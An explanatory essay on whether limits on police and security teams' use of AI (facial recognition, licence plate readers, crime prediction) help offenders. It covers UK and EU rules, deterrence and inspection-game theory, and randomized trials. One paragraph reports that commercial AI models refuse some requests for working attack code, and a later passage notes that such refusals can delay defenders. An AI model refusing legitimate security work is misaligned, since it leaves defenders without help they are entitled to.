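# Do Restrictions on Defenders' Use of AI Help Attackers?

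## The claim that rules on police and security teams help criminals

Police forces use artificial intelligence to recognize faces, read license plates, search video and predict where crime is likely. Company security teams use it to look for weak points in their own software and signs of a break-in. Legislatures, city councils and the companies that make AI limit some of these uses out of concern about privacy, fairness, wrongful arrest or misuse. Police chiefs, security firms and ministers often reply that the limits help criminals, because criminals ignore them.

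The claim treats crime as a contest between a defender and an offender. A defender is an institution, such as a police force or a security team, that protects others from crime or intrusion. People in computer security usually call the offender an attacker. A restriction is any rule that limits a defender's use of an AI tool, such as a law, a duty to test the tool, or a limit the software maker has built into it.

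### Rowley's claim and Liberty's reply

Sir Mark Rowley, who heads London's Metropolitan Police (the Met), made this argument in June 2026 in *The Commissioner's full speech on the Met's use of technology*. He said that criminals "don't have to play by any rules". They exploit other people's data instead of protecting it, he said, and governance and procurement rules don't slow them down. He argued that police would fail if they had to wait for new legislation every time a new capability appeared, because technology changes faster than the law.

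Rowley objected to the delay caused by writing a new statute for each new tool, not to rules in general. He pointed with approval to the Human Rights Act, the Investigatory Powers Act, data protection law, and the five or more regulators and commissioners who already oversee the police. He also promised human oversight at every stage. Legislation was one of four barriers he listed, along with limited technology budgets, the division of policing into 43 forces, and slow procurement.

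Liberty, a British civil liberties organization, answered a week later. In *Police use of AI*, Cardoso (2026) conceded that a new law for every tool would be impractical, and proposed instead one general framework that can adapt, rules on what police may buy, and a regulator with real power over the police. Cardoso responded to the line about criminals and rules by arguing that police must follow rules if they want the public to trust new technology, because they can spy on people, use force against them and lock them up. A lack of freedom had not held forces back so far, since one mapping project found more than 70 AI tools in use across England and Wales. In one of Cardoso's cases, West Midlands Police banned visiting football fans from a match partly because of false information that Microsoft's Copilot had generated and officers had not properly checked. A rule requiring them to check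 it would have taken some of their time but prevented a scandal.

The two sides disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Both prefer general law to tool-by-tool law, but they differ on whether Britain already has it. Rowley thinks it does, and he could cite a court ruling. According to Computer Weekly's *Metropolitan Police chief warns against law updates amid substantial tech expansion*, the High Court had dismissed a challenge to the Met's policy on live facial recognition, which uses cameras to compare passing faces with a watchlist. But in December 2025 the Home Office, the ministry in charge of policing, had described the same body of law as a "patchwork" that did not give police the confidence to use facial recognition at much greater scale. If that is right, unclear law is holding back police use of the technology, and a new statute could increase that use even if it set limits.

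Rowley and Cardoso also disagree about trust. Rowley said that technology builds trust, and cited support from around 80 percent of Londoners for live facial recognition. Cardoso thinks trust has to come first. Trust matters practically as well as morally, because police learn of most crimes from victims or witnesses, and people who distrust the police may stop reporting them. Lax rules could therefore help offenders too, though Cardoso offered no measurement of that effect. Rowley named no crime that a rule had allowed to happen. His evidence was about how useful the tools are, not how much harm the rules do.

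### How the main tools work

Facial recognition software finds a face in an image, converts its features into a string of numbers, and compares that string with others made from stored photographs. Live facial recognition does this with footage of people walking past cameras on a van or a lamppost. When a face is similar enough to one on a watchlist, the system alerts officers nearby, who decide whether to stop the person.

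In retrospective facial recognition, an investigator takes an existing picture, such as a frame from a shop's security camera, and searches a photo database for the face. The software returns the most likely matches for a person to check. This matters for the argument about offenders because a retrospective search can identify an unknown suspect, while live systems mostly find people whom police are already looking for.

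A license plate reader is a camera that photographs passing plates, turns each image into text and checks it against a list of stolen or wanted vehicles. Many systems also store every reading with its time and place, so a detective can look up days later which cars passed the scene of a robbery.

Gunshot detection systems use microphones, usually on roofs and poles. The sound of a shot reaches each microphone at a slightly different time, and software uses those differences to work out the location. The system, often with a human listener's help, tries to rule out fireworks and backfiring cars before it alerts police.

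Crime prediction software comes in two forms. Place-based programs use the type, time and location of past crimes to rank small areas by the chance of another crime soon, which helps commanders decide where to send patrols. Person-based programs use data such as arrest records to give individuals a risk score. Both learn from the crimes police recorded, which differ from the crimes that took place.

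### Four kinds of restriction

The simplest restriction is a ban. In 2019, San Francisco became the first major American city to ban government use of facial recognition, including by police, according to the New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Slowing Down Artificial Intelligence in Policing* (2026). Boston and Portland later enacted similar restrictions, and Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing. Other police departments gave up tools voluntarily. Los Angeles police dropped two prediction programs, PredPol and LASER, after critical audits, and Chicago ended a list that scored people's risk of involvement in violence after evaluators found little evidence that it reduced crime. If a tool had no effect on crime, dropping it would not have helped offenders.

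The European Union's AI Act has the most elaborate conditions on the use of AI. Article 5 prohibits police from using "real-time remote biometric identification" in publicly accessible places, which in practice mostly means live facial recognition. The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Police cannot avoid the prohibition by adding a short delay to the video.

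*Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists three exceptions to the ban on live identification by police. Police may use it to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to prevent a specific and imminent threat or a terrorist attack, or to look for a suspect in a serious offense that is listed in an annex to the Act and carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. The exceptions apply only where a member state has passed its own law allowing them. In a country without such a law, police may not use live identification even to find an abducted child.

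Where a national law does exist, each use still needs advance approval from a judge or an independent authority. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the remaining steps. Police must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they deploy the system and must register it in an EU database. Two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. In an emergency, police may start at once and request approval within 24 hours. If approval is refused, police must stop and delete the data, as the European Commission's *Recital 35* requires. Except in cases of terrorist threats, police may look only for a specific person. This rule does restrict police, since the Met's practice of scanning a crowd against a whole watchlist would probably be illegal in any EU country.

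Retrospective searches face lighter rules. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, police must get authorization beforehand or request it within 48 hours, but they need none to make an initial identification of a potential suspect from facts tied to an offense. That exemption covers a detective trying to identify a suspect from a frame of shop footage. Police may not run untargeted searches or make a decision that harms someone based only on a match. These duties are not yet in force. The European Commission now gives their starting date as 2 December 2027, after an amending law moved it from August 2026. The Act bans systems that judge a person's risk of offending solely from profiling or personality traits, but it does not ban place-based crime prediction.

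Some rules keep a tool legal but require testing and oversight. The British government chose this approach on 4 November 2026. In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), ministers promised a specific law allowing police to use facial recognition only when officers believe wanted people could be in the area. Independent testers would check police technologies for bias by age, gender and race. A new watchdog would oversee present and future tools, and in extreme cases could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using one.

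The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the fuller response to the government's consultation, lists support for the adoption of new surveillance technologies among the framework's aims. The government does not present the plan as a way of holding police back, and it follows an £11 million investment to triple the number of live facial recognition vans. Much of the plan remains vague. William Webster, the official who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras, welcomed it in the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). He also asked what the tests of necessity and proportionality would be, who would judge whether a technology works, and whether the watchdog would have enough resources. On 17 November the government had still not put the bill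 before Parliament.

Police did not wait for a statute. The Met first used live facial recognition in 2016, at the Notting Hill Carnival. In the speech where he warned against waiting for legislation, Rowley announced fixed cameras for central London. By 20 November 2026, 100 Met officers were trying out handheld devices that scan the face of a person in front of them, to which the campaign group Big Brother Watch (2026) objected. A restriction can help offenders only if it stops uses that would otherwise have happened, and the missing statute does not seem to have stopped much facial recognition in London. The Met might have moved faster still with clear legal backing, as the Home Office's remark about police confidence suggests, but that would be a reason to pass the law.

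AI companies also restrict defenders through refusals, in which an AI model declines a request or helps only in vague terms. Commercial models such as Claude and ChatGPT refuse some requests for working attack code, because a security team testing its own servers and an intruder breaking into somebody else's would ask for much the same thing. The companies set these limits rather than legislatures, and a security team may discover them only in the middle of a job.

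### What it would mean for offenders to gain

If a restriction does limit what defenders do, offenders might commit more crime, commit the same amount but get caught less often, or change their methods faster than defenders can respond. People who say that rules help criminals seldom specify which of these they mean, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The usual measure of how often police catch offenders is the clearance rate, the share of recorded crimes that police solve, usually by arrest. This rate can stay the same even when banning a police tool leads to more crime. In a hypothetical city with 1,000 recorded burglaries a year, police solve 150, a clearance rate of 15 percent. If the city bans a tool that helps detectives name suspects, police might solve only 120, and the rate would fall to 12 percent with no change in the number of burglaries. If the city instead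 bans a tool that deters burglars, burglaries might rise to 1,100. If police solve 165 of those, the clearance rate is still 15 percent, despite the 100 additional burglaries.

Lower clearance rates may lead to more crime later, if offenders notice that they are less likely to be caught or if those still at large keep offending, but that claim needs separate evidence.

The clearance rate can also change when offenders' behavior has not. Rowley said that one in three registered sex offenders whom officers stopped in live facial recognition operations were breaching their conditions, and that police had not been detecting these breaches before. The share was much lower at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, where police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaches, about 8 percent. Each arrest for a breach adds one recorded offense and one solved offense,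 so recorded crime and the clearance rate both rise.

The figures that British officials quote in favor of facial recognition mix these outcomes together. Rowley credited it with contributing to more than 2,000 arrests since 2024, but that count doesn't show how many of those people officers would have found anyway. For a pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, between October 2025 and March 2026, the Home Office reported both 173 arrests and a 10.5 percent fall in overall crime from the year before. The fall bears more directly on whether crime itself went down, but it compares Croydon only with its own past, so it also reflects anything else that changed in those months.

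Other figures are about speed. Software that analyzes video saved the Met 454 officer days over 23 major investigations, about 20 days per investigation. Its drones reach incidents in around two minutes, compared with nine for officers. A rule that took those tools away would slow the police down. Whether it would let anyone get away with a crime depends on what officers do with the time they save, and on whether arriving seven minutes sooner changes the outcome.

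Speed matters more in computer security. When a flaw in a widely used program becomes public, attackers start writing code to exploit it while defenders test and install the fix. If an AI model's refusal delays a security team by a day, attackers have one more day to exploit the flaw. Some of them may use that day to commit a crime, but if none do, the delay won't appear in any statistic.

The outcome to check therefore depends on the tool. A ban on retrospective facial recognition removes a way of naming unknown suspects, so the harm should appear first in the clearance rate. Place-based prediction is meant to put patrols where crime is about to happen, so the relevant measure is the amount of crime. Gunshot detection is harder to assess, because a city that switches off its microphones will probably record less gunfire the next month, regardless of how much shooting there is.

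## What theory says must be true for the claim to hold

The claim that rules on defenders help criminals may rest on any of three arguments. Only two of them depend on criminals ignoring the rules.

### Three arguments inside one slogan

One argument concerns tools that attackers and defenders use for the same task, most clearly finding flaws in software. Suppose, with invented figures, that a security team needs ten days to find and fix a flaw in its own server, and intruders need twelve to find it and write an attack, so they are two days too late. If a rule on the team's AI tool adds five days to its work but doesn't slow the intruders, they have three days in which the attack succeeds. If the rule slowed both sides by five days, the intruders would still be two days late. The harm comes from slowing defenders more than attackers, so it matters whether attackers can get an equally good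 tool without the restriction. In *Can We Make Crime Prevention Adaptive by Learning from Other Evolutionary Struggles?*, the criminologist Paul Ekblom (1999) warned that criminals could misuse the software defenders use to test internet security.

Another argument is that banning defenders' use of AI can lower an attacker's risk of being caught. A shoplifter needs no AI to steal a coat, but facial recognition may identify the shoplifter from the shop's footage and so raise the risk of arrest.

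The remaining argument is that offenders can change their methods overnight, faster than the police can respond. A police force has to find the budget, run a tender and assess the effect on privacy before it gets a new tool, and by then the offenders may be using different methods.

The arguments differ in what would happen if offenders obeyed every rule that binds defenders. Intruders would lose their unrestricted flaw-finding tools, and the security team would get its two-day lead back. Fraudsters would have to file an impact assessment before each new scam, so they would change their methods more slowly. The shoplifter, who never used AI, would go on stealing coats.

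The line about criminals who play by no rules matters to the shared-tool and speed arguments but not to the detection argument. Rowley used it when discussing data, governance and procurement, but the 2,000 arrests he credited to live facial recognition are evidence about detection. A ban on the technology could raise theft by lowering the risk of arrest, even if no criminal used AI.

### Becker's model of deterrence

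The standard account of how a lower risk of arrest leads to more crime comes from the economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of an essay from 1968. Becker did without special theories of criminal character and assumed that offenders choose much as other people do. A person commits an offense if it promises more than the same time and effort would bring elsewhere. The number of offenses, O, then depends on the probability of conviction, p, the punishment that follows a conviction, f, and everything else that bears on the choice, u, such as wages from honest work or the risks attached to other crimes:

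O = O(p, f, u)

A rise in p or f lowers O. Suppose a thief expects $200 from a theft, has a 10 percent chance of conviction, and regards the punishment as equal to losing $1,000. On average the theft brings $200 − 0.10 × $1,000, or $100. If new cameras raise the chance of conviction to 11.6 percent, the average falls to $84. A thief who could earn $90 honestly in the same time now stops stealing, while one who could earn only $20 continues. A change that small affects only people for whom theft was only slightly better than honest work.

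Technology enters Becker's model through the cost of catching people. Fingerprinting, wiretapping and computers lower the cost of any given number of convictions, so restricting such a tool raises that cost. Crime rises only if police respond by accepting a lower probability of conviction, p, instead of spending more on detectives to keep p where it was.

Becker drew on early work by Smigel and Ehrlich, who used data from American states to study seven serious crimes. The probability of conviction usually had a bigger effect than the severity of punishment. This supports the worry about restrictions, because facial recognition and license plate readers affect the probability of conviction. But the effects were modest, with an elasticity generally below one in size, meaning that a one percent rise in the chance of detection went with a fall in crime of less than one percent. Comparisons between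 states also have a weakness that Becker's summary does not resolve. A crime wave can overwhelm the police and lower the conviction rate, which looks the same in the data as weak policing causing crime.

### The chain of conditions

For the detection argument to succeed in a particular city, five things must all be true.

1. The restriction binds, which means that it actually stops some use of the tool. The missing British statute mostly did not.
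2. The tool works. It has to lift the chance of conviction above what police would achieve with the same money and staff and no tool. An arrest that ends without a conviction counts for less.
3. Offenders respond to the added risk, or police lock up enough of them to matter. Ekblom (1997), in *Gearing Up Against Crime*, described interviews with active burglars in St. Louis who needed money at once and shut out thoughts of the consequences so that they could act. A slightly higher chance of conviction may not deter people like that, though they can't burgle houses from prison.
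4. Displacement does not cancel the gain. Displacement is crime that police prevent in one place, time or form and that reappears in another. Becker noted evidence that offenders switch between types of offense, while the reviews that Ekblom cited found displacement to be partial at worst. Later studies, which a later section covers, measured it directly.
5. The restriction prevents less harm than it causes.

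The first four conditions multiply together, so weakness in any one of them shrinks the result. Every number in the following example is invented. A city would have 10,000 thefts a year without a certain tool. The elasticity of theft with respect to detection is −0.3, so a 10 percent rise in detection cuts theft by 3 percent. Full use of the tool raises detection by 16 percent. A quarter of the thefts the tool prevents happen in neighboring towns instead.

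| Use of the tool | Rise in detection | Thefts in the city | Thefts that move next door | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Full | 16% | 9,520 | 120 | 9,640 |
| Half | 8% | 9,760 | 60 | 9,820 |
| 95 percent | 15.2% | 9,544 | 114 | 9,658 |

A rule that removes half of the tool's use adds 240 thefts in the city, which is 9,760 minus 9,520. It adds 180 overall, because 60 of those thefts would otherwise have happened next door. As a single line of arithmetic:

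10,000 × 0.3 × 0.16 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 180

If the rule removes only 5 percent of use, perhaps because it bars only a few kinds of search, it adds 24 thefts locally and 18 overall. For the same tool and city, the harm is a tenth as large. In this example, the share of use that the rule removes matters as much as whether the tool works, which is what people tend to argue about when they debate restrictions.

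The number of added thefts also depends on the elasticity. If it were −1, about as strong as the early American estimates would allow, the rule that halves use would add 800 thefts locally and 600 overall. If it were zero, and prison made no difference either, the rule would add none. Sometimes prevention in one place lowers crime in the places around it instead of displacing crime there, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. In that case the overall loss from a restriction is larger than the local one.

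Whether the rule is a mistake also depends on its benefits. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that it prevents 30 wrongful arrests a year. If it leads to 180 more thefts, it is worth having if one wrongful arrest is worse than six thefts. If it leads to only 18 more, it is worth having if a wrongful arrest is worse than 0.6 of a theft, and hardly anyone would dispute that it is.

Becker's framework allows this comparison. He asked how much enforcement minimizes society's total loss, which he defined as the damage from crime plus the costs of catching and punishing offenders. Beyond some point, another conviction costs more than the damage from the crimes it deters, so it is best to leave some offenders uncaught. Becker counted spending on police and courts as the cost of catching people. If a tool causes mistaken arrests or loss of privacy, those belong in that cost too.

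Rules can also be too strict or too lax, according to *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime, Measurement, and Justice*, a summary of an economic paper from the Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University. Officers under heavy scrutiny police less because they fear making false arrests, and crime rises. Under weak accountability, they investigate less carefully, and courts convict more innocent people. The effect of heavy scrutiny is also hard to study, because officers record less crime, so recorded crime falls while actual crime rises.

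### Tsebelis's inspection game

In Becker's model the authorities choose p and offenders react to it. In practice police also react to offenders, sending officers where they expect to find crime. The political scientist George Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, thought that this changed the answer. A person deciding whether to carry an umbrella can't affect the probability of rain, but a driver deciding whether to speed faces police who are making their own decision. Tsebelis called treating the second problem like the first the Robinson Crusoe fallacy.

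Economists call the resulting game the inspection game. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) sets out the payoffs. An offender gains g from a crime and, if caught, also receives a punishment f, which is larger than g. Each check costs the police k, and catching an offender is worth v to them, where v is larger than k.

Let x be the share of people who offend. A check catches an offender with probability x, so on average it brings the police x × v and costs them k. If x × v is greater than k, police gain from checking, so they check everyone. Offenders then stop, since f exceeds g. But once nobody offends, each check costs k and catches no one, so police stop checking and crime comes back, which means neither side can settle on doing one thing all the time.

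The only resting point is one where police gain nothing by checking more or less, and offenders gain nothing by offending more or less. For the police that means x × v = k, which gives

x = k / v

If y is the chance of a check, offending brings an offender g − y × f on average, which is zero when y = g / f.

In this model, x, the share of people who offend, depends only on the police's costs and rewards. With invented numbers, if a check costs $50 and a catch is worth $1,000, 5 percent of people offend. Doubling the punishment halves the number of checks but leaves crime at 5 percent. If new paperwork requirements raise the cost of a check to $60, crime rises to 6 percent. Any restriction that raises the cost of a check therefore raises crime by the same proportion, in this case a fifth.

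In the model, the cost of a check does not appear in the formula for y, so police check as often after the rule as before it, and an offender's risk of capture stays the same. Crime rises until each check is worth its cost again. A city that judged the rule by its clearance rate would therefore miss the harm, as in the hypothetical city where burglaries rose by 100 and the rate stayed at 15 percent.

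The other consequence is more favorable to rules, because a restriction may change v as well as k. If a second person must confirm every facial recognition match, each check costs more, but a confirmed match may stand up better in court and so be worth more. If v and k both rise by a fifth, crime does not change.

At the extreme, a rule could make enforcement so expensive that catching violators is never worth the cost. Franckx (2002), in *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices*, worked out that in this case an agency responsible for inspecting firms or individuals would never inspect them, and they would all break the rules as much as they like.

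### Objections to the inspection game

The result that punishment does not affect crime drew immediate objections. In an exchange by Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990), Bianco argued that a one-shot game is the wrong model because police and offenders meet repeatedly. Ordeshook argued that two players were too few and that Tsebelis had made technical errors. Tsebelis defended the original analysis.

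Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, challenged the order of moves in Tsebelis's model. If police announce a policy and stick to it, offenders respond to the announcement, and Tsebelis's result no longer holds. The argument applies to restrictions as well as punishments. Suppose a force cares about preventing crime and can commit to checking just often enough to deter offending. A rule that makes each check slightly more expensive then leaves crime unchanged, as long as the force still finds the commitment worthwhile. Police make such commitments through rosters and annual budgets, but they also move officers around from day to day, which is closer to what Tsebelis assumed.

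Hirshleifer and Rasmusen also showed that even when both sides move at once, the result holds only if choices are all-or-nothing and changes in payoffs are small. Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, replied with two models, one in which each side is unsure about the other and one with more than two options, and reached the same conclusion as before. Franckx later found that when police cannot commit themselves and offenders choose from a fixed set of options, small changes in fines do not affect offending, but large ones can.

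Ishikawa and Fontanari objected that real populations are finite. They simulated 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors who copy more successful peers, and ran each setting 100,000 times. Chance fluctuations eventually eliminated one behavior. Crime usually died out when punishments were very heavy or barely larger than the gain from crime, and it did best when punishments were in between. Without chance, crime rises and falls in cycles but still averages k / v over a cycle.

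Their most unsettling result is that when the force is tiny relative to the population and crime starts below k / v, checks aren't worthwhile, so inspectors stop making them and eventually everyone offends. A rule that raises k raises that threshold, and could in principle leave a low-crime place below it. However, the simulated inspectors can only copy one another, so checks never resume once the last inspector stops, whereas a real police chief could order officers to resume them.

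Most of this dispute is about punishment, but a restriction on police affects the other half of the model, the costs and rewards of enforcement. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, tested that half in a laboratory. The 200 participants were either "citizens", who could steal money from each other, or "inspectors", who could pay to detect the thieves. Stronger incentives for inspectors reduced theft, as the model predicts, but also led them to check more often, which it does not predict. This suggests that a rule that weakens incentives to enforce the law would lead to more crime and less checking, so some of the harm might show up in the clearance rate after all. However, volunteers playing for small sums are very different from a robbery squad, and the experiment strengthened incentives rather than weakening them.

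Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, explain that people departed from the model because they think only a limited number of steps ahead. They therefore respond to their own incentives more directly than perfect strategists would, which brings real behavior closer to Becker's model. In both models, costlier enforcement tends to mean more crime, but the models differ on whether offenders would also run a lower risk.

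### Ekblom's arms race

Becker and Tsebelis both take each side's methods as given. The speed argument, like Ekblom's work, is about what happens when those methods change. In 1997 Ekblom, then a Home Office researcher, argued that every preventive measure eventually becomes obsolete, because offenders learn to beat it or new technology opens a way around it. He compared this to the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, where you have to keep running just to stay in the same place.

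His best example, taken from the criminologist Neal Shover, is the safe. By 1900, makers had turned to manganese steel because it resisted drills. After the First World War, thieves cut through it with oxyacetylene torches, so makers added layers of copper to carry the heat away. Thieves switched to the locks, and some bought safes legally and took them apart to find the weak points. After the Second World War, drill bits tipped with carbide and diamond briefly made safes vulnerable again, until makers developed new laminates that broke most bits. Better alarms then left thieves too little time to work. Those who could not afford the electronics or learn the skills to defeat the alarms gave up safecracking.

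Safecrackers obeyed no rules either, but they lost because keeping up had become too expensive for them. Freedom from rules is one advantage among several, and money and expertise can outweigh it.

Ekblom's account is still discouraging for a defender who adopts late. A new product reaches the market with little protection, offenders reap what he called a crime harvest, and defenders then fit a remedy. A late remedy prolongs the harvest. Ekblom (2015), in *Terrorism*, noted that species that cannot match their predators' latest weapons seldom die out completely but end up in marginal niches, and suggested that societies that cannot or will not keep up may suffer something similar.

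In the same chapter, Ekblom made a speed argument close to Rowley's. Many terrorist groups feel free to use violence and intrusion, while the security side has to respect human rights and avoid spreading fear. Lawmaking is also slow, though he thought some of that slowness was justified, because laws rushed through to deal with a particular crime or terrorist problem have tended to misfire.

His account also implies that any single restriction can do only limited harm, because a force that loses one tool loses only a temporary advantage. Ekblom considered the capacity to learn and upgrade as important as any individual defense. On that reasoning, a ban on one product should do less lasting damage than an approval process that delays every product. Rowley's objection to writing a new statute for each new tool fits the theory well, more so than an objection to banning one particular use.

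Ekblom suggested that security standards specify performance, such as how long a lock must resist an expert, rather than a particular type of lock. Such standards go out of date more slowly and let designers vary their solutions, so that a thief who defeats one lock has not defeated them all. Rules on police AI could likewise set a limit on error rates, which can stay relevant for several generations of software, rather than regulate a named technique that may be obsolete within one.

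How much this matters depends on the offender. Ekblom described casual criminals as people who rarely move from an easy opportunity to a harder, riskier one, and terrorists as persistent and inventive. Credit card fraudsters are closer to the inventive type. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, an American organization that collects research for police, reported that fraud losses fell markedly after banks checked more transactions and sent new cards by safer mail. Losses later rose again as internet shopping grew and organized gangs began counterfeiting cards. Ekblom admitted in 1997 that researchers had little systematic knowledge of how offenders develop new methods and pass them on, and his own evidence was mostly case histories and analogies.

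More enforcement can even speed up the race between attackers and defenders. *Dynamic monitoring of adaptive fraud* (Baha, 2022) models a fraudster who can secretly invest in hiding fraud and an inspector who can invest in uncovering it. If fines or monitoring become too heavy, the fraudster starts hiding, the inspector has to respond, and average fraud can rise. In that model, a limit on monitoring could sometimes reduce fraud.

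## Randomized trials of police technology

Banning a tool that does not work gives offenders no advantage and may free money for something that does. Anyone who says that restricting a tool helps criminals therefore has to show that the tool works, and the best evidence for that is a randomized trial.

### Why random assignment matters

Draft One, a program from the body camera maker Axon, turns the audio of an incident into a draft police report. Police in Fort Collins, Colorado, found that reports took eight minutes on average with the program and 23 minutes without it, according to KQED, a California public broadcaster. But officers may have used it mostly for simple incidents, or the fastest writers may have been the first to try it. Either would produce a gap even if the program saved no time.

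Random assignment removes this problem. If researchers draw lots to decide which officers get the program, both groups will tend to have similar shares of fast writers and easy cases, and to be similar in ways nobody thought to measure. A difference between the groups then comes from the program or from chance.

The same problem affects crime figures. Police often buy a tool after a year of unusually high crime, and crime tends to fall after such a year anyway. A before-and-after comparison counts the whole fall as an effect of the tool.

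Researchers judge whether chance could explain a result by calculating p, the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the tool had no effect. By convention, they call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. A result that is not significant does not prove that the tool is useless, because the trial may have been too small to detect a benefit.

### License plate readers

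Lum, Hibdon and colleagues (2011), in *License Plate Reader (LPR) Police Patrols in Crime Hot Spots*, ran a trial in Alexandria and Fairfax County, Virginia. They randomly assigned 15 of 30 small areas with a lot of car theft to patrols by cars with plate readers, while the rest got ordinary policing. Four officers worked 30 days each and moved between areas in half-hour visits. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime programs, the two groups did not differ significantly in car theft, other car-related offenses or overall crime in the 30 days after the patrols ended.

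The patrols may have been too light to change anything, since few thieves would have had reason to notice them. Carr reports in *Estimating the Crime Prevention Effects of License Plate Readers* that the readers produced only 33 matches in the whole trial, 10 of which involved a stolen car or plate.

In Taylor, Koper and Woods (2011), in *Combating Auto Theft in Arizona*, the comparison was more informative, because the same officers worked with and without the readers. A four-car auto theft unit in Mesa patrolled stretches of road that car thieves were likely to use. The researchers randomly assigned 45 routes to patrols with readers, 45 to patrols in which officers typed in plates by hand, and 27 to normal policing. Each patrolled route got about an hour a day for eight days. The two kinds of patrol produced these results:

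| First phase, 30 weeks | With readers | Typing by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Plates checked | 457,369 | 59,073 |
| Matches to stolen cars | 16 | 6 |
| Matches to stolen plates | 8 | 0 |
| Arrests for stolen cars or plates | 4 | 0 |
| Stolen cars recovered with someone inside | 4 | 0 |
| Stolen cars recovered empty | 6 | 5 |

The plate readers clearly helped officers find stolen cars. The differences in plates checked and in matches were statistically significant, but there were so few arrests that two or three more or fewer would have changed the result. The readers found more stolen cars because they checked many more plates. Officers checking by hand found one for about every 9,800 plates, compared with about 28,600 for the readers, perhaps because the officers chose which plates to check. Officers could not safely stop some of the matched cars and lost them in traffic.

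A second phase covered larger areas, each about a square mile. Over both phases the unit worked 192 shifts, about half of that time with readers. The readers led to five arrests for stolen cars or plates, or about one for every 19 shifts with readers. Taylor and colleagues attributed this partly to low car theft in Mesa at the time and to the random schedule, which kept officers from choosing locations based on the latest thefts.

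Car theft did not fall on the routes with license plate readers, but it fell briefly in the first phase on the routes where officers typed in plates by hand. Taylor and colleagues suspected that those officers were easier to see because they drove slowly through parking lots and side streets, while officers with readers made a quick pass and then parked. If that is right, a city that banned readers and had the same officers type in plates by hand might have recovered fewer cars but also had fewer stolen for a few weeks. However, the drop in theft did not recur in the second phase.

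A later trial in a large suburban jurisdiction compared patrols with and without readers, covering 785 patrols at 33 hot spots over four and a half months. Officers with readers recovered more stolen cars but did not make more arrests. The readers did not make new calls to police less likely while officers were there or delay the next call after they left.

CrimeSolutions rates plate readers "Ineffective" based on the Virginia and Arizona trials. The rating covers only whether crime fell, so it leaves out the benefit to owners whose cars are recovered.

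In all three trials the plate readers were on patrol cars. City Journal, an American policy magazine, objects that the results are weak evidence about the fixed cameras that many departments now rent, which watch the same road continuously. Newer systems can also record a car's color and type, according to the National Policing Institute's *A Multi-Site Evaluation of Automated License Plate Readers*. Detectives can search weeks of stored readings, which is a different use from alerting an officer to a passing car. Banning fixed cameras could therefore hurt policing more than these trials suggest, but the evidence on their effects comes from comparing places rather than from random assignment.

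### Crime prediction software

The police department in Shreveport, Louisiana, ran the first published randomized trial of predictive policing in 2012. Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood (2014) evaluated it for RAND, an American research institute, in *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment*. Three police districts got maps of the blocks most likely to have a property crime in the next month, and money for overtime patrols there. Three similar districts also ran overtime operations, but sent officers to places where crimes had recently clustered.

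This is the right comparison for judging a ban, because a city that bans prediction software can still map past crimes. The trial found no significant difference in property crime between the two groups of districts. When researchers accompanied officers on patrol, some officers looked at a new map and said they already knew where the hot spots were.

Two of the three districts with predictions, which shared a commander, had 35 percent less property crime than their comparison districts in the first four months, a significant difference. Their officers looked for people with serious criminal records who were breaking minor ordinances, and questioned residents after each burglary or theft. The third district concentrated on drugs and truancy and saw no significant change. Officer hours across the program then fell from 1,144 in August to 410 in September, and the early gain did not last. RAND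 could not tell whether the maps, the tactics or the hours had produced it. With six districts and few crimes per month, the trial could have missed a moderate effect.

Supporters of prediction software can cite the Los Angeles trial with the most confidence. In *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015), a program and a human analyst each marked 20 squares, 150 meters on a side, where they expected burglary and car crime. A random draw then decided which map went to patrol officers, who did not know that there were two kinds. The trial ran for a total of 510 days across three police divisions.

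The program predicted crime better than the analysts did. Its squares contained 4.2 percent of the crimes on the days when officers used them, compared with 2.2 percent for the analysts' squares on the days when officers used those. A gap that large would very rarely occur by chance (p = 0.0002).

Mohler and colleagues also reported that the program cut crime by 7.4 percent, but this number is not the difference between program days and analyst days. They fitted a line to each kind of day:

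crimes that day = the division's average + β × minutes of patrol in the squares

On program days β was −0.00098, or about one fewer crime per 1,000 minutes of patrol (p = 0.022). At the average amount of patrol, that comes to 4.3 fewer crimes a week in a division that would otherwise have about 58, which is the 7.4 percent reduction. On analyst days β was −0.00047 and not statistically significant (p = 0.36).

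Nobody randomized the minutes of patrol. Officers went to the squares when they had no calls to answer, so they probably had less time to go on days with a lot of crime. Crime would then look lower on days with more patrol even if patrol had no effect. This bias should affect both kinds of days, so the gap between the two lines is better evidence about the program than either line alone. That gap is about 0.0005, with a standard error of about 0.0007, so it could easily be due to chance.

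Because the days were assigned at random, total crime on program days and analyst days can also be compared directly. In the Foothill division, police recorded 346 burglaries and car crimes on 62 program days and 347 on 62 analyst days. In North Hollywood, the averages were 8.7 a day with the program and 8.9 without it. The published counts for the third division, Southwest, leave out some shifts. Although the program picked better squares, total crime was about the same on both kinds of day.

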